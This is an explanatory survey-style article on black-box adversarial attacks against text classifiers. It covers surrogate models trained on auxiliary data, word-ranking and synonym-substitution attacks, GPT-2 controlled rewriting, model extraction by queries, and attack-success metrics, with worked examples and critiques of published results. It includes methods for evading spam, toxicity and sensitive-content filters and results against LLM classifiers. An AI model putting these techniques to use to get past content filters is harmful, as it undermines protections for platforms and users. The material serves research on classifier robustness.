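# Black-Box Attacks on Text Classifiers Through Surrogate Models Trained on Auxiliary Data

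## What a surrogate-model attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a set of classes. Online services use them to filter spam, flag abusive posts and sort reviews into positive and negative. A surrogate-model attack is a way to make a classifier err without seeing its parameters. The attacker trains their own classifier, the surrogate model, and searches for small edits to a text that change the surrogate's prediction. They then submit the edited text to the classifier they want to fool, the victim model. The attack succeeds if the edits transfer, meaning that the edited text also fools the victim model.

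Attacks on text classifiers predate the neural networks now used for most text classification. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of more than 1.5 million attacked texts, traces the attacks to spammers who began evading spam filters nearly twenty years earlier.

A modern classifier usually computes a probability for every class and outputs the class with the highest one. Given a harsh film review, it might compute 0.94 for "negative" and 0.06 for "positive", and output "negative". With two classes, an attacker only needs to push the 0.94 below 0.5 to change the answer.

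Researchers call an input that does this an adversarial example, or an adversarial text when the input is text. Here x is the original text, y is its correct class, f is the victim model and x′ is the edited text. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) requires that f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y, and that an ideal classifier would still assign x′ to y. The last condition is the main difficulty, because no ideal classifier is available to check it. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the distinction disappears.

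### Why editing words differs from changing pixels

The idea came from image recognition. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker who knows the model can compute whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error. Shifting every pixel slightly in that direction often changes the prediction, and a person looking at the picture notices nothing.

Text does not allow this because words are discrete. No word lies one per cent of the way from "awful" to "good". An attacker can convert each word into an embedding, a vector that represents it, and compute the same directions of change there. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a small step away from a word's vector can end at a point that matches no word. The attacker therefore has to choose from a list of real replacements, and the number of combinations grows fast. With 50 candidate replacements for each word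 of a 20-word review, there are 475,000 ways to change exactly two words. Most methods therefore work out which words matter before trying replacements.

Readers also notice edits to words more readily than edits to pixels, and a spelling or grammar checker may catch or undo them before the text reaches the classifier. A more serious problem is that a small edit can change what the text means. Removing the word "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of another animal. If an edit turns a negative review into a positive one, a classifier that labels it "positive" is correct, so the attack has failed.

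### One review from start to finish

The victim model labels the review "A tedious film with an awful script", the victim text, as negative. An attacker wants to change the label while human readers still understand the review as negative. The probabilities below are invented, but the search follows the procedure in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), simplified to two classes.

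The attacker first gathers auxiliary data, meaning any texts that can help train the surrogate model. Suppose they find 2,000 public reviews of books and kitchen appliances, each already marked positive or negative. They train a surrogate classifier on these reviews. Because they own the surrogate, they can read its probabilities as often as they like without paying or being noticed.

Next they look for the words that hold the prediction in place. The surrogate gives the review a probability of 0.06 for "positive". The attacker deletes one word at a time and records how much that probability rises:

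priority of word w = P(positive | review without w) − P(positive | review)

Without "tedious", the probability of "positive" is 0.31, so the word scores 0.25. Without "awful" it is 0.27, for a score of 0.21. Deleting "film" barely changes it. The attacker therefore starts with "tedious", tries a list of synonyms in its place and keeps the one that raises the probability the most. Say this is "plodding", which raises it to 0.34. The attacker then does the same with "awful", and "dire" raises it to 0.58. The search stops because the surrogate now predicts "positive". It would also have stopped if the edited review had become too different from the original on a similarity measure, whatever the surrogate's prediction.

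Finally, the attacker submits "A plodding film with a dire script" to the victim model. The edits have transferred if the model labels the sentence "positive", but it may also label it "negative". Perhaps buyers of kitchen appliances seldom write "plodding", so the surrogate never learned what the word implies, while the victim was trained on hundreds of film reviews that use it. In that case, the edits only exploited a gap in the surrogate's training. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, explains that success depends on how closely the surrogate's decision boundaries resemble the victim's where it matters, and on whether the search finds changes that work on models other than the surrogate.

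### What the attacker can observe

How much of this an attacker needs depends on their access to the victim model. In the white-box case, they have full access, including the architecture and parameters, and can directly compute each word's effect on the victim model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, consider this unrealistic for most outside attackers but useful for developers testing their own systems. All other cases are black-box.

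Probability-based access, which papers usually call the soft-label setting, gives the attacker the most information of any black-box case. The victim model returns its class probabilities along with its answer, so an attacker can run the deletion test on it directly and needs no surrogate, but this takes many queries. The seven-word review above takes one query for the unedited text, seven for the deletions, and another for every synonym tried. A service can limit the number of queries or notice a stream of near-identical texts.

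With hard-label access, the victim model returns only the predicted class, without confidence scores. Saxena (2020) argues in *TextDecepter* that this setting fits real systems for sentiment analysis and for detecting toxic content. The deletion test now reveals very little, because the victim returns "negative" whether or not "tedious" is in the text. Methods for this setting have to infer the victim's decision boundary from many such answers.

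In the no-query case, the attacker gets no feedback from the victim model during the search and can measure the effect of changes only on the surrogate. *Q-FAKER* (2025) assumes an attacker who has neither the victim's predicted labels nor its training data, trains the surrogate on a different dataset, and gets one attempt per text. *No Query, No Access* (2025) assumes the attacker has less data, starting with only the victim texts and publicly available pretrained models. Attackers with query access may still want a surrogate, since each test they run on it saves a query to the victim model.

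An attack that makes no queries may still be scored on more than one submission. Liu and colleagues prepare K edited versions of each text without consulting the victim model, and count the attack as a success if any of them fools it. An attacker in the setting *Q-FAKER* describes would have to choose one version without knowing whether it would work.

### Attack success rate and similarity score

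The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) gives the common definition:

ASR = number of successful attacks / number of attempted attacks

An attack counts as successful there only if the edited text also satisfies all the constraints on how far it may depart from the original. Other papers use a different denominator. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which deals mostly with images, defines a fooling rate Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fooled the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fooled the victim. This rate excludes every text for which the search on the surrogate failed.

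The choice of metric can greatly change the reported result. Suppose a victim model classifies 180 of 200 reviews correctly, and an attacker targets those 180. The search finds edits that fool the surrogate for 120 of them, and the attacker gives up on the other 60. Of the 120 edited reviews, 54 fool the victim model. The attack success rate (ASR) is 54/180, or 30%, while the fooling rate is 54/120, or 45%. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which tests an influential word-replacement attack called TextFooler, instead reports accuracy before and after the attack, which here would be 90% and 63%.

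The ASR also depends on how many submissions are allowed per text. Wang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two large language models prompted to act as classifiers. On a dataset of Twitter messages labelled with six emotions, their average ASR was 45.53% with one edited version per text and 69.43% when success with any of five versions counted. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same denominator and the same number of submissions per text.

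ASR takes no account of whether the text still means what it did. For that, most papers compute a similarity score. A pretrained model converts the original and the edited text into embeddings u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of components, but this example uses two. If the original review has the embedding (3, 4) and the edited one has (4, 3), both vectors have length 5 and the score is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. An edit that changed the embedding to (5, 0) would score 15/25 = 0.60.

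Attacks use the score to limit edits as well as to measure the result. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 0.94, so the first of these edits would pass and the second would not. *BERT is Robust!* lists limits of 0.878 for TextFooler and 0.936 for BAE, another word-replacement attack. These figures come from embedding models different from the one Wang and colleagues use, so a higher limit in one paper does not necessarily mean a stricter attack.

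There is also reason to doubt that the score measures meaning very closely. In the results of *Is BERT Really Robust?*, a linear fit between the share of words changed and the average similarity gave an r-squared of 0.94 for text classification, so the averages were almost predictable from that share alone, without knowing which words were substituted. Asking people is slower but more direct. For part of its collection, *TCAB* had crowd workers check whether attacked texts kept their original label.

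### A classification of attacker knowledge

Papers on black-box attacks often compare methods that assume quite different attackers. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four questions about what the attacker has.

They ask whether the attacker can query the victim model interactively before sending the final input. Their example of an attacker who cannot is a malware author with no way to test the malware against the victim's detection system. If the attacker can query the model, they ask how detailed the feedback is: the predicted class alone, the probabilities of the top k classes, or the probabilities of all classes. Their remaining questions are about the quality and quantity of the auxiliary data the attacker has at the start.

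Quality in this scheme means overlap with the victim's training data, in either the inputs or the labels. Auxiliary data overlap completely if they come from the same distribution as the victim's training data, with the same kind of inputs and the same classes. Low-quality data overlap only partially or not at all. If the scheme is applied to text, film reviews sorted by genre would share inputs but not labels with a victim model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. Appliance reviews marked positive or negative would share the labels but differ in vocabulary and topic, a difference called domain shift. Label errors don't affect this measure of quality, so film reviews from the same distribution would still count as complete overlap if a third of their labels were wrong, although they might train a poor surrogate.

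Suya and colleagues divide data quantity into two levels, sufficient and not sufficient, and attach no number to either. Data are sufficient if the attacker can train a useful model with them, for example one whose accuracy is at most some chosen margin below the victim's. In their work on text, Wang and colleagues give their attacker 50 texts. They also list few-shot auxiliary data among the difficulties that real attackers may face, without fixing a number. "Few-shot" usually means anything from a handful of texts to a few dozen. Whether 50 texts are sufficient in Suya and colleagues' sense depends on the task and on what the attacker adds to them, since a pretrained language model brings knowledge from its own training data. For this reason, Suya and colleagues treat the availability of pretrained models as a side question to their four main ones.

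The four questions produce 24 combinations. The table shows the ones for which the survey found at least one published attack.

| Overlap with victim's training data | Amount of auxiliary data | No queries | Hard label | Top-k probabilities | All probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not sufficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None | Sufficient | – | – | – | – |
| Partial | Not sufficient | Yes | – | – | Yes |
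| Partial | Sufficient | – | – | – | – |
| Complete | Not sufficient | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Complete | Sufficient | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

Half of the cells are empty, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of low-quality data. Suya and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most realistic situation, because anyone can collect large amounts of roughly similar material from the internet, but hardly anyone can sample from a company's private training set. The top row also covers less work than it appears to, because it includes, for convenience, attacks that use no auxiliary data, and its single entry under top-k probabilities represents one paper.

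The paper suggests that some of these gaps may reflect technical difficulty as well as neglect. To test one of them, it adapts a strong attack that normally needs all of the victim model's probabilities to work with only the top one. The adapted attack clearly beat the one existing method for that setting. Despite having the top probability as extra information, it usually lost to an attack that uses only the predicted class.

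The counts in the table cover image research up to 2023, and the pattern for text may well differ. *Q-FAKER* trains its surrogate on a different dataset from the victim's, which comes close to one of the cells that the image survey found empty. The text literature is much smaller, though, and in 2026 Liu and colleagues still called transfer attacks on text underexplored.

### Where the surrogate's labels come from

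The classification leaves out where the surrogate model's training labels come from, which matters a good deal for text. Auxiliary texts are easy to collect, but each one needs a label, which the attacker can get from existing annotations, the victim model or a clustering algorithm.

Existing annotations are labels that people gave to a dataset for some other purpose, like the appliance reviews in the example above. They require no contact with the victim model, but the dataset's classes may not match the victim's, and its texts may come from another domain.

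An attacker with query access can instead send unlabelled texts to the victim model and use its outputs as labels, as Papernot and colleagues did in early work on image classifiers. The surrogate then learns to reproduce the victim's labels, including its mistakes, which the attacker wants to copy. Each label requires one query, so this method is unavailable to an attacker who cannot query the victim.

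Clustering can label texts without annotators or queries. A pretrained model turns each text into an embedding, an algorithm groups embeddings that lie close together, and the group's number serves as the label. This is a pseudo-label because neither a person nor the victim model assigned it. *No Query, No Access* builds the training set for its surrogate models this way. The method assumes that texts with similar meanings have nearby embeddings and that the groups are related to the victim's classes. Because the algorithm has no information about the task, it might separate horror films from comedies as readily as good reviews from bad ones. In an untargeted attack, the attacker doesn't need to know which class each group represents. It is enough to find edits that move a text from one group to another and hope that the victim's prediction changes too.

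Attackers can also combine these sources. Wang and colleagues query the victim model for the labels of 50 texts, then cluster the texts, each paired with its labels, into three groups. These groups serve as coarse labels that each cover several of the victim's finer ones, so "joy" and "love" might end up in the same group. They report one query per attacked text, which is the final submission. That count excludes the 50 queries used to train the surrogate, which add little to the total when an attacker submits thousands of texts but make up most of it when the attacker submits only ten.

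## Surrogates trained on labelled data from another source

An attacker who knows the victim model's task can train a surrogate on a public dataset that people have labelled for the same or a similar task. The surrogate learns from different texts than the victim did, so the two models may rely on different words.

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explain2Attack* that the attack might still work because restaurant and film reviews differ mainly in topic, and people praise or criticise both in similar language. A model that learns this language from one set of reviews should recognise much of it in the other.

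How much the attacker relies on that similarity depends on what the surrogate does. Explain2Attack uses its surrogate only to decide which words to replace first, then queries the victim model about every replacement. A later attack, *Q-FAKER*, uses its surrogate to write the new text as well and never queries the victim model.

### Ranking words with a selector network

TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn and querying the victim model, so a 215-word film review takes about 215 queries before the attack replaces any words. Explain2Attack gets the ranking from a surrogate instead.

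The attacker chooses a substitute dataset from a similar domain and trains two networks on it together. The first, called the selector, reads a whole text and picks k words, where k is a number the attacker sets in advance. The second is a classifier that sees only those k words and has to predict the label. The classifier can do well only if it receives informative words, so training the pair teaches the selector which words indicate the label. The formal goal is to

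maximise I(X_S; Y), where S is the set of k positions that the selector picks

Here X_S stands for the selected words and Y for the label. I is the mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the words reduces uncertainty about the label. If half of all reviews are negative, the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit. If 90% of the reviews containing "awful" are negative, seeing that word lowers the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53. The word "film" is equally common in both kinds of review, so seeing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Maximising the mutual information directly is intractable, so Hossam and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it. They also use Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the all-or-nothing choice of words with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through it during training.

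After training, the attacker discards the classifier and keeps the selector. The selector scores every word in a victim text in one pass, and the attacker sorts the words by score.

The replacement stage runs on the victim model. The attacker takes the highest-scoring word, finds its nearest synonyms by cosine similarity of embeddings, and submits one version of the text for each synonym. If any version changes the label and stays above the similarity limit, the attack returns the version most similar to the original. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the synonym that most lowers the victim's probability for the correct class and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if no words are left.

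This procedure needs the victim's probabilities and would not work as written with hard-label access. An attacker who has those probabilities could also run TextFooler, so the surrogate only saves queries.

### How many queries the selector saved

Hossam and colleagues tested the attack on sentiment classifiers for three collections of film reviews: IMDB, the much shorter reviews in MR, and a set from Amazon. They used Yelp, a collection of business reviews, mainly as a substitute dataset. The victim models were a convolutional network (WordCNN), a recurrent network (WordLSTM) and BERT, a pretrained language model.

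Explain2Attack fooled the victim models about as often as TextFooler did. It cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 92.18% to 11.32%, an attack success rate (ASR) of about 88%, while TextFooler cut it to 11.88%. Across all eight pairings of victim and dataset, Explain2Attack's ASR ranged from about 85% to 99.9%, and the victim's accuracy under the two attacks never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The attacks differed more in the resources they required.

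| Victim model | Dataset | Average words per text | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, Explain2Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, Explain2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDB | 215 | 980.5 | 873.5 | 18.7 | 22 |
| WordCNN | IMDB | 215 | 444 | 404.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| WordLSTM | IMDB | 215 | 500.2 | 440.5 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| WordCNN | Amazon | 100 | 378.7 | 349.4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
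| WordLSTM | Amazon | 100 | 392.7 | 369.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| BERT | MR | 20 | 181.6 | 184.07 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| WordCNN | MR | 20 | 112.8 | 108.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| WordLSTM | MR | 20 | 117.5 | 114.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The attack saved 9% to 12% of the queries on IMDB and 6% to 8% on Amazon. On MR it saved 3% to 4% against two victim models but used slightly more queries against BERT. Hossam and colleagues attribute this pattern to text length, since ranking words one by one takes more queries in a longer text.

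That explanation is sound, but it implies that the savings should have been larger. Skipping the ranking should save about one query per word, or about 215 on an average IMDB review. The net saving on IMDB was 107 queries against BERT, 60 against WordLSTM and 40 against WordCNN. The replacement stage used up at least half of the potential saving, because the borrowed ranking led the attack to try more words.

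Explain2Attack also changed more words than TextFooler in every pairing, and over 50% more against WordCNN on IMDB. This undermines one of the paper's measures of efficiency, the number of queries divided by the number of changed words, because an attack can lower that ratio simply by changing more words. Against BERT on MR, Explain2Attack used more queries than TextFooler but still had the better ratio, 38.6 compared with 43.5.

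The weaker ranking may be due to domain shift, but the training goal may also contribute. The selector learns which words are enough to predict a label, whereas an attacker needs to know which words would change the prediction if replaced. In "A tedious film with an awful script", the word "awful" is enough to identify a negative review, so a selector restricted to one word could ignore "tedious". If an attacker then replaces only "awful", the prediction may stay negative because of "tedious". The published comparison does not separate these two possible causes.

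Hossam and colleagues report results only for the substitute dataset that worked best against each victim, which gives the attacker some hindsight. A real attacker would have to choose a dataset before seeing any results, or use queries to compare the candidates. Similarity of subject may be a poor guide to that choice. Yelp's business reviews worked best against the BERT model trained on IMDB film reviews, even though the experiments also included film reviews from Amazon. Yelp has 560,000 training texts and the Amazon set has 25,000, so size may have mattered more than subject.

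The surrogate's architecture also affected success. Hossam and colleagues left it to future work to determine when attacks transfer and to train the selector on the victim's outputs. An attacker might combine several datasets or architectures instead of relying on one. Yu, Chen and He (2024) do this in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks* by combining ABP, a score that guides word substitutions, across models and domains.

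Some of the published edits are also weaker than the success rates suggest. One review compares a film with "High Fidelity", and the attack changes the title to "high faithful". Another edit turns "movie thinks" into "cinematography concepts". A reader could probably still guess the reviewer's opinion, but would notice something wrong with the sentence.

### Rewriting half a text with GPT-2

*Q-FAKER* removes the queries that Explain2Attack still needed. Its surrogate adds a single classification layer to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The attacker freezes GPT-2's parameters and trains only the added layer on a labelled dataset for the victim's task. The surrogate can then both classify and generate text.

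In the experiments, when the victim learned to detect spam from the Assassin e-mail collection, the surrogate learned from the Enron collection. The attacker still has to know the victim's task, which the paper lists as a limitation.

To attack a text, the attacker gives GPT-2 the first half and discards the rest. GPT-2 then writes a new ending while the classification layer steers it towards the wrong class. This is a form of controlled generation, a technique best known from Dathathri and colleagues' *Plug and Play Language Models* (2020). In slightly simplified form, the usual update is

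H′ = H + α · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇_H log P(a | H)

H is GPT-2's internal state after it has read the text so far, and a is the class the attacker wants. The gradient g is the direction in which a small change to H would most increase the surrogate's probability for a, and α sets the size of the step from H to H′. GPT-2 computes its probabilities for the next word from H′ instead of H, chooses a word and adds it to the text, and then the process repeats. The attack changes H because H is made of continuous numbers and can be moved along a gradient, which discrete words cannot.

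Pushing the state too far can make the text incoherent. The attack therefore mixes the steered probabilities with the ones GPT-2 would normally have produced:

P_final(w) ∝ P_steered(w)^λ · P_original(w)^(1−λ)

*Q-FAKER* sets λ to 0.97. If a word has a probability of 0.30 before steering and 0.10 after it, the mixture gives about 0.103, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The steered model almost entirely determines the result, and the original probabilities matter mainly for words that GPT-2 would almost never write without steering.

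The attacker submits the finished text to the victim model once. The attack does not search over synonyms or apply a similarity limit like the one Explain2Attack uses to reject bad edits.

### A generator trained on earlier attacks

*CT-GAT* (Lv, Dai and colleagues, 2023) also generates whole texts and can attack a victim model that it has never queried, but it is trained on about 1.5 million existing adversarial examples from several tasks. Its sequence-to-sequence model, which reads one text and writes another, learns from these examples to turn an ordinary text into an adversarial one.

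The method assumes that edits which fooled many earlier classifiers share something that will also fool a new one. The generator learns what attacks look like, whereas a surrogate trained on labelled texts learns to tell spam from ordinary mail. In one e-mail sentence, the generator changed the surname "frevert" to "frev3rt" and "office" to "ofifce". Such misspellings leave the meaning fairly clear, but a spelling checker could catch many of them.

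The training data are also harder to obtain than ordinary labelled texts, because someone must first attack other classifiers to produce them. *Q-FAKER* describes the cost of training such generators as extremely high. Its surrogate needs only pretrained GPT-2, one added layer and a public dataset.

### Results by task

*Q-FAKER* evaluates the attack on four detection tasks, with two datasets per task and 1,000 test texts per dataset. The main victims are BERT models. The attack success rate (ASR) was 54.6% and 43.3% on the two datasets for detecting sensitive information, but only 5.1% and 0.7% on the two spam datasets. When rival attacks were limited to ten queries per text, Q-FAKER had the highest ASR on every dataset except HSOL, a collection of toxic and ordinary posts. CT-GAT, whose training data included HSOL, scored about 2.7 percentage points higher there.

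A second experiment is more informative about transfer. The rival attacks could query a BERT model without limit while editing the texts. The edited texts were then tested on a convolutional network that had different training data and no pretraining. BERT-Attack, one of the rivals, uses BERT itself to suggest replacement words. The table gives the ASR against the convolutional network in per cent.

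| Dataset | Task | Average text length | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | CT-GAT | Q-FAKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAS | Sensitive information | 29.3 | 6.80 | 33.80 | 4.00 | 64.60 |
| HSOL | Toxicity | 14.3 | 37.00 | 49.40 | 43.20 | 49.40 |
| Assassin | Spam | 308.5 | 4.89 | 17.72 | 11.20 | 23.50 |
| Amazon-LB | Disinformation | 100.1 | 4.43 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 6.39 |

Q-FAKER has a large advantage over other attacks only on sensitive information. On toxicity, it ties with BERT-Attack, and on disinformation all four attacks mostly fail. CT-GAT does far better on HSOL, which was part of its training data, than on FAS, so the edits its generator learned do not transfer equally well to every task.

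Length probably explains part of the failure on spam. The average text has about 22 words in one sensitive-information dataset and 29 in the other, but over 300 in both spam datasets. Keeping half of each text leaves the victim with 11 original words from a 22-word sentence but 155 from a 310-word e-mail. Those 155 words may contain enough offers, links or sales phrases to identify the message as spam, whatever text GPT-2 generates after them.

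Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the disinformation texts in the table were even harder to attack than the spam e-mails, though only a third as long. The victim model also matters. On Assassin, the attack fooled the convolutional network 23.5% of the time, more than four times the higher of its two success rates against BERT on spam.

The amount of auxiliary data is another possible cause. The surrogate used to attack the Enron victim was trained on Assassin, which has only 2,081 training texts, while the two sensitive-information datasets have 33,814 and 51,098. These experiments vary text length, task and training-set size together, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

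### Whether the rewritten text keeps its label

The success rate on sensitive information may be high because a sentence's sensitivity can depend on a single detail, which a rewrite can remove. The paper gives the example of a sentence about two Enron executives, Frevert and Whalley, who were part of the company's office of the chairman. The attack keeps the names but changes the ending to say that the two are part of the same Enron group. The new sentence is fluent but no longer mentions their position. If their position was the sensitive part, a victim model that labels the new sentence harmless is correct.

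The steering method makes it more likely that an attack will change the text's actual sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues designed the method to produce text that has a chosen attribute, such as positive sentiment, so an attacker who steers the second half of a negative review towards "positive" may just get praise. The surrogate's gradient doesn't distinguish between words that only fool a classifier and words that also change how a reader would judge the review.

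The similarity scores are low enough to allow such changes. Measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, Q-FAKER's average was 0.75 on Amazon-LB but only 0.53 on HSOL, 0.55 on the second disinformation dataset and 0.57 on Jigsaw, the second toxicity dataset. TextFooler uses the same encoder and rejects edits that score below 0.878, so edits with these average scores would fail its check. In the paper's tests on Jigsaw, keeping less than half of the original text raised the ASR but sharply lowered the similarity score. Raising λ, which gives the steering more influence, improved the ASR only slightly. A good part of the attack's success may therefore come from discarding original words rather than from the gradients.

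*Q-FAKER* puts more weight on fluency and grammar, where it does well. Its texts on Amazon-LB had an average perplexity of 25.95, compared with 1,280.94 for BERT-Attack. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so low scores are expected for text that a language model wrote. GPT-4o-mini judged 166 texts that both attacks had changed successfully, and chose Q-FAKER's version as more natural 102 times and BERT-Attack's 64 times. On preservation of meaning, the split was 84 to 82.

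Human judgements are the best evidence that rewriting preserves labels. Four people assessed 50 pairs of original and rewritten texts from each of two datasets. On FAS, their labels matched the dataset's labels for 84% of the originals and 82% of the rewrites, and they rated how well the rewrites preserved meaning at 3.84 out of 5. On the second dataset, agreement fell from 97% to 94%. If rewriting had often changed the correct label, agreement should have fallen further. However, the paper does not report separate figures for sensitive and harmless sentences. A harmless sentence will usually stay harmless after a rewrite, so any label changes would mostly be among the sensitive ones.

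It is also unclear whether the second dataset was HSOL, as the paper's text says, or Assassin, as its results table says. This affects how to interpret another experiment, in which large language models classified the rewritten texts from a prompt alone. On HSOL, the ASR was 42.5% for LLaMA-7B, 43.9% for Mistral-7B and 42.8% for Gemma2-9B. Such similar rates across three models with different training could mean that the attack transfers unusually well, but they could equally mean that about two in five of the rewritten posts were no longer toxic and the models were right. DeepSeek-7B changed its answer on only 8.8%, which counts against the second explanation, although its accuracy on the original posts was also lower. If the human judgements came from HSOL, they are good evidence that the posts kept their labels, but if they came from Assassin, the published results include no human check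 on any toxicity dataset.

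## Surrogates trained on the victim model's answers

An attacker with query access can train the surrogate on the victim model's answers instead of labels from people. Researchers call this model extraction and mostly study it as a form of theft, since a competitor could copy a paid service without collecting any training labels. An attacker who wants to fool the victim uses the copy only to find edits that might do so.

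Labels from the victim match its classes exactly, but they don't remove domain shift. The victim's answers about appliance reviews may still reveal little about how it treats a word like "plodding".

### Learning from probabilities and from hard labels

The training objective depends on what the victim returns. Let p_v(k | x) be the victim's probability for class k given text x, and p_s(k | x) the surrogate's. With access to probabilities, the attacker can train the surrogate to reproduce them by minimising the squared difference:

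L_prob = average over queries x of Σₖ (p_s(k | x) − p_v(k | x))²

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*, use this loss in a new version of Explain2Attack. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the victim's predicted class ŷ(x), and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L_hard = average over queries x of −ln p_s(ŷ(x) | x)

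Suppose the victim gives "A tedious film" a probability of 0.94 for "negative" and "A slow film" only 0.55, while a half-trained surrogate gives both 0.80. Under the first loss, the errors are 2 × 0.14² = 0.039 and 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, and training raises the surrogate's probability for the first text and lowers it for the second. The second loss uses only the label, which is "negative" for both texts, so both have the same error, −ln 0.80 = 0.22, and training pushes both probabilities towards 1.

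The hard labels don't show how close "A slow film" is to the decision boundary. The surrogate can learn that "slow" is weaker than "tedious" only from other texts in which the difference changes the label. A label from a two-class victim carries at most one bit, so an attacker may need many labels to locate the boundary.

### Enlarging a small set of images

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed that an attacker with hard-label access could start training a surrogate from about a hundred inputs. The victim models classified images, but much of the later work on text builds on the method.

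The attacker collects a small seed set, asks the victim to label it and trains a first surrogate. They then make one new image x′ from every image x in the set:

x′ = x + λ · sgn(∂p_s(ŷ(x) | x) / ∂x)

The derivative measures how the surrogate's probability for the victim's label changes with each pixel. The function sgn keeps only the sign, and λ sets the step size. For an image with two pixels of values (0.5, 0.2) and derivatives (2, −0.3), a step of λ = 0.1 produces (0.6, 0.1). The attacker has the victim label the new images, trains a new surrogate on the enlarged set and repeats. Papernot and colleagues chose these directions because the surrogate's output changes along them, so the victim's labels there should give more information about its decision boundary. When they added random noise to the images instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

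The researchers tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on data its users uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and treated the resulting classifier as the victim. The first surrogate started from 150 images from the same digit collection, and the second from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the first surrogate classified 81.20% of test images correctly and the second 67.00%. Attacks that changed each pixel by 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale fooled the victim on 84.24% of images when made with the first surrogate and 78.72% when made with the second.

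The less accurate surrogate was therefore nearly as useful for the attack. An experiment with traffic signs had a similar result. A surrogate that started from 500 images was about 11 percentage points less accurate than two that started from 1,000, but its edits transferred about as well or better. Papernot and colleagues concluded that surrogate accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated.

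The set doubles in every round, so n seeds require n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced this number by letting the set double for the first σ rounds and then adding only κ randomly chosen new images per round:

queries = n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

For 100 seeds and ten rounds, setting σ to 3 and κ to 400 reduces the total number of queries from 102,400 to 3,600. The modified method also reverses the sign of λ every three rounds, because repeated steps in one direction eventually produce invalid pixel values. With a neural network as both victim and surrogate, the reversal raised agreement from 78.01% to 89.28%. Limiting the number of queries as well lowered it to 82.90%, still above the original method.

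The type of surrogate mattered too. A support vector machine surrogate learned to copy another support vector machine but agreed with a neural network on only about 12% of images, close to chance with ten digits. A digit classifier hosted by Amazon was a logistic regression, according to Amazon's documentation. Images from a logistic regression surrogate trained with 800 queries fooled it 96.19% of the time, compared with 87.44% for a neural network surrogate.

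The enlargement step doesn't work on text because words are discrete. An attacker can use gradients to choose which words to swap, but this had limited success when Krishna, Tomar and colleagues tried it in early experiments on model extraction. They then used much larger sets of queries that don't depend on the surrogate.

### Random words as queries

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, found that an attacker can copy a text classifier without sending it any meaningful sentences. The victim models were BERT-large models fine-tuned for particular tasks, and the attacker started from the same public BERT model.

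The simplest queries were sequences of words drawn at random from the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles. A classifier of film-review sentences assigned one of them, "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society", a 99.45% probability of being positive. A second set used real Wikipedia sentences, with rare words replaced by common ones. The table gives the results for three classification tasks. In SST2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage.

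| Task | Queries | Query texts | Victim's answers | Victim accuracy (%) | Copy accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | Random words | Probabilities | 93.1 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| SST2 | 67,349 | Wikipedia | Probabilities | 93.1 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| SST2 | 67,349 | Wikipedia | Hard labels | 93.1 | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | Random words | Probabilities | 85.8 | 76.3 | 80.4 |
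| MNLI | 392,702 | Wikipedia | Probabilities | 85.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | Wikipedia | Hard labels | 85.8 | 77.1 | 80.9 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | Wikipedia | Probabilities | 76.1 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | Wikipedia | Hard labels | 76.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
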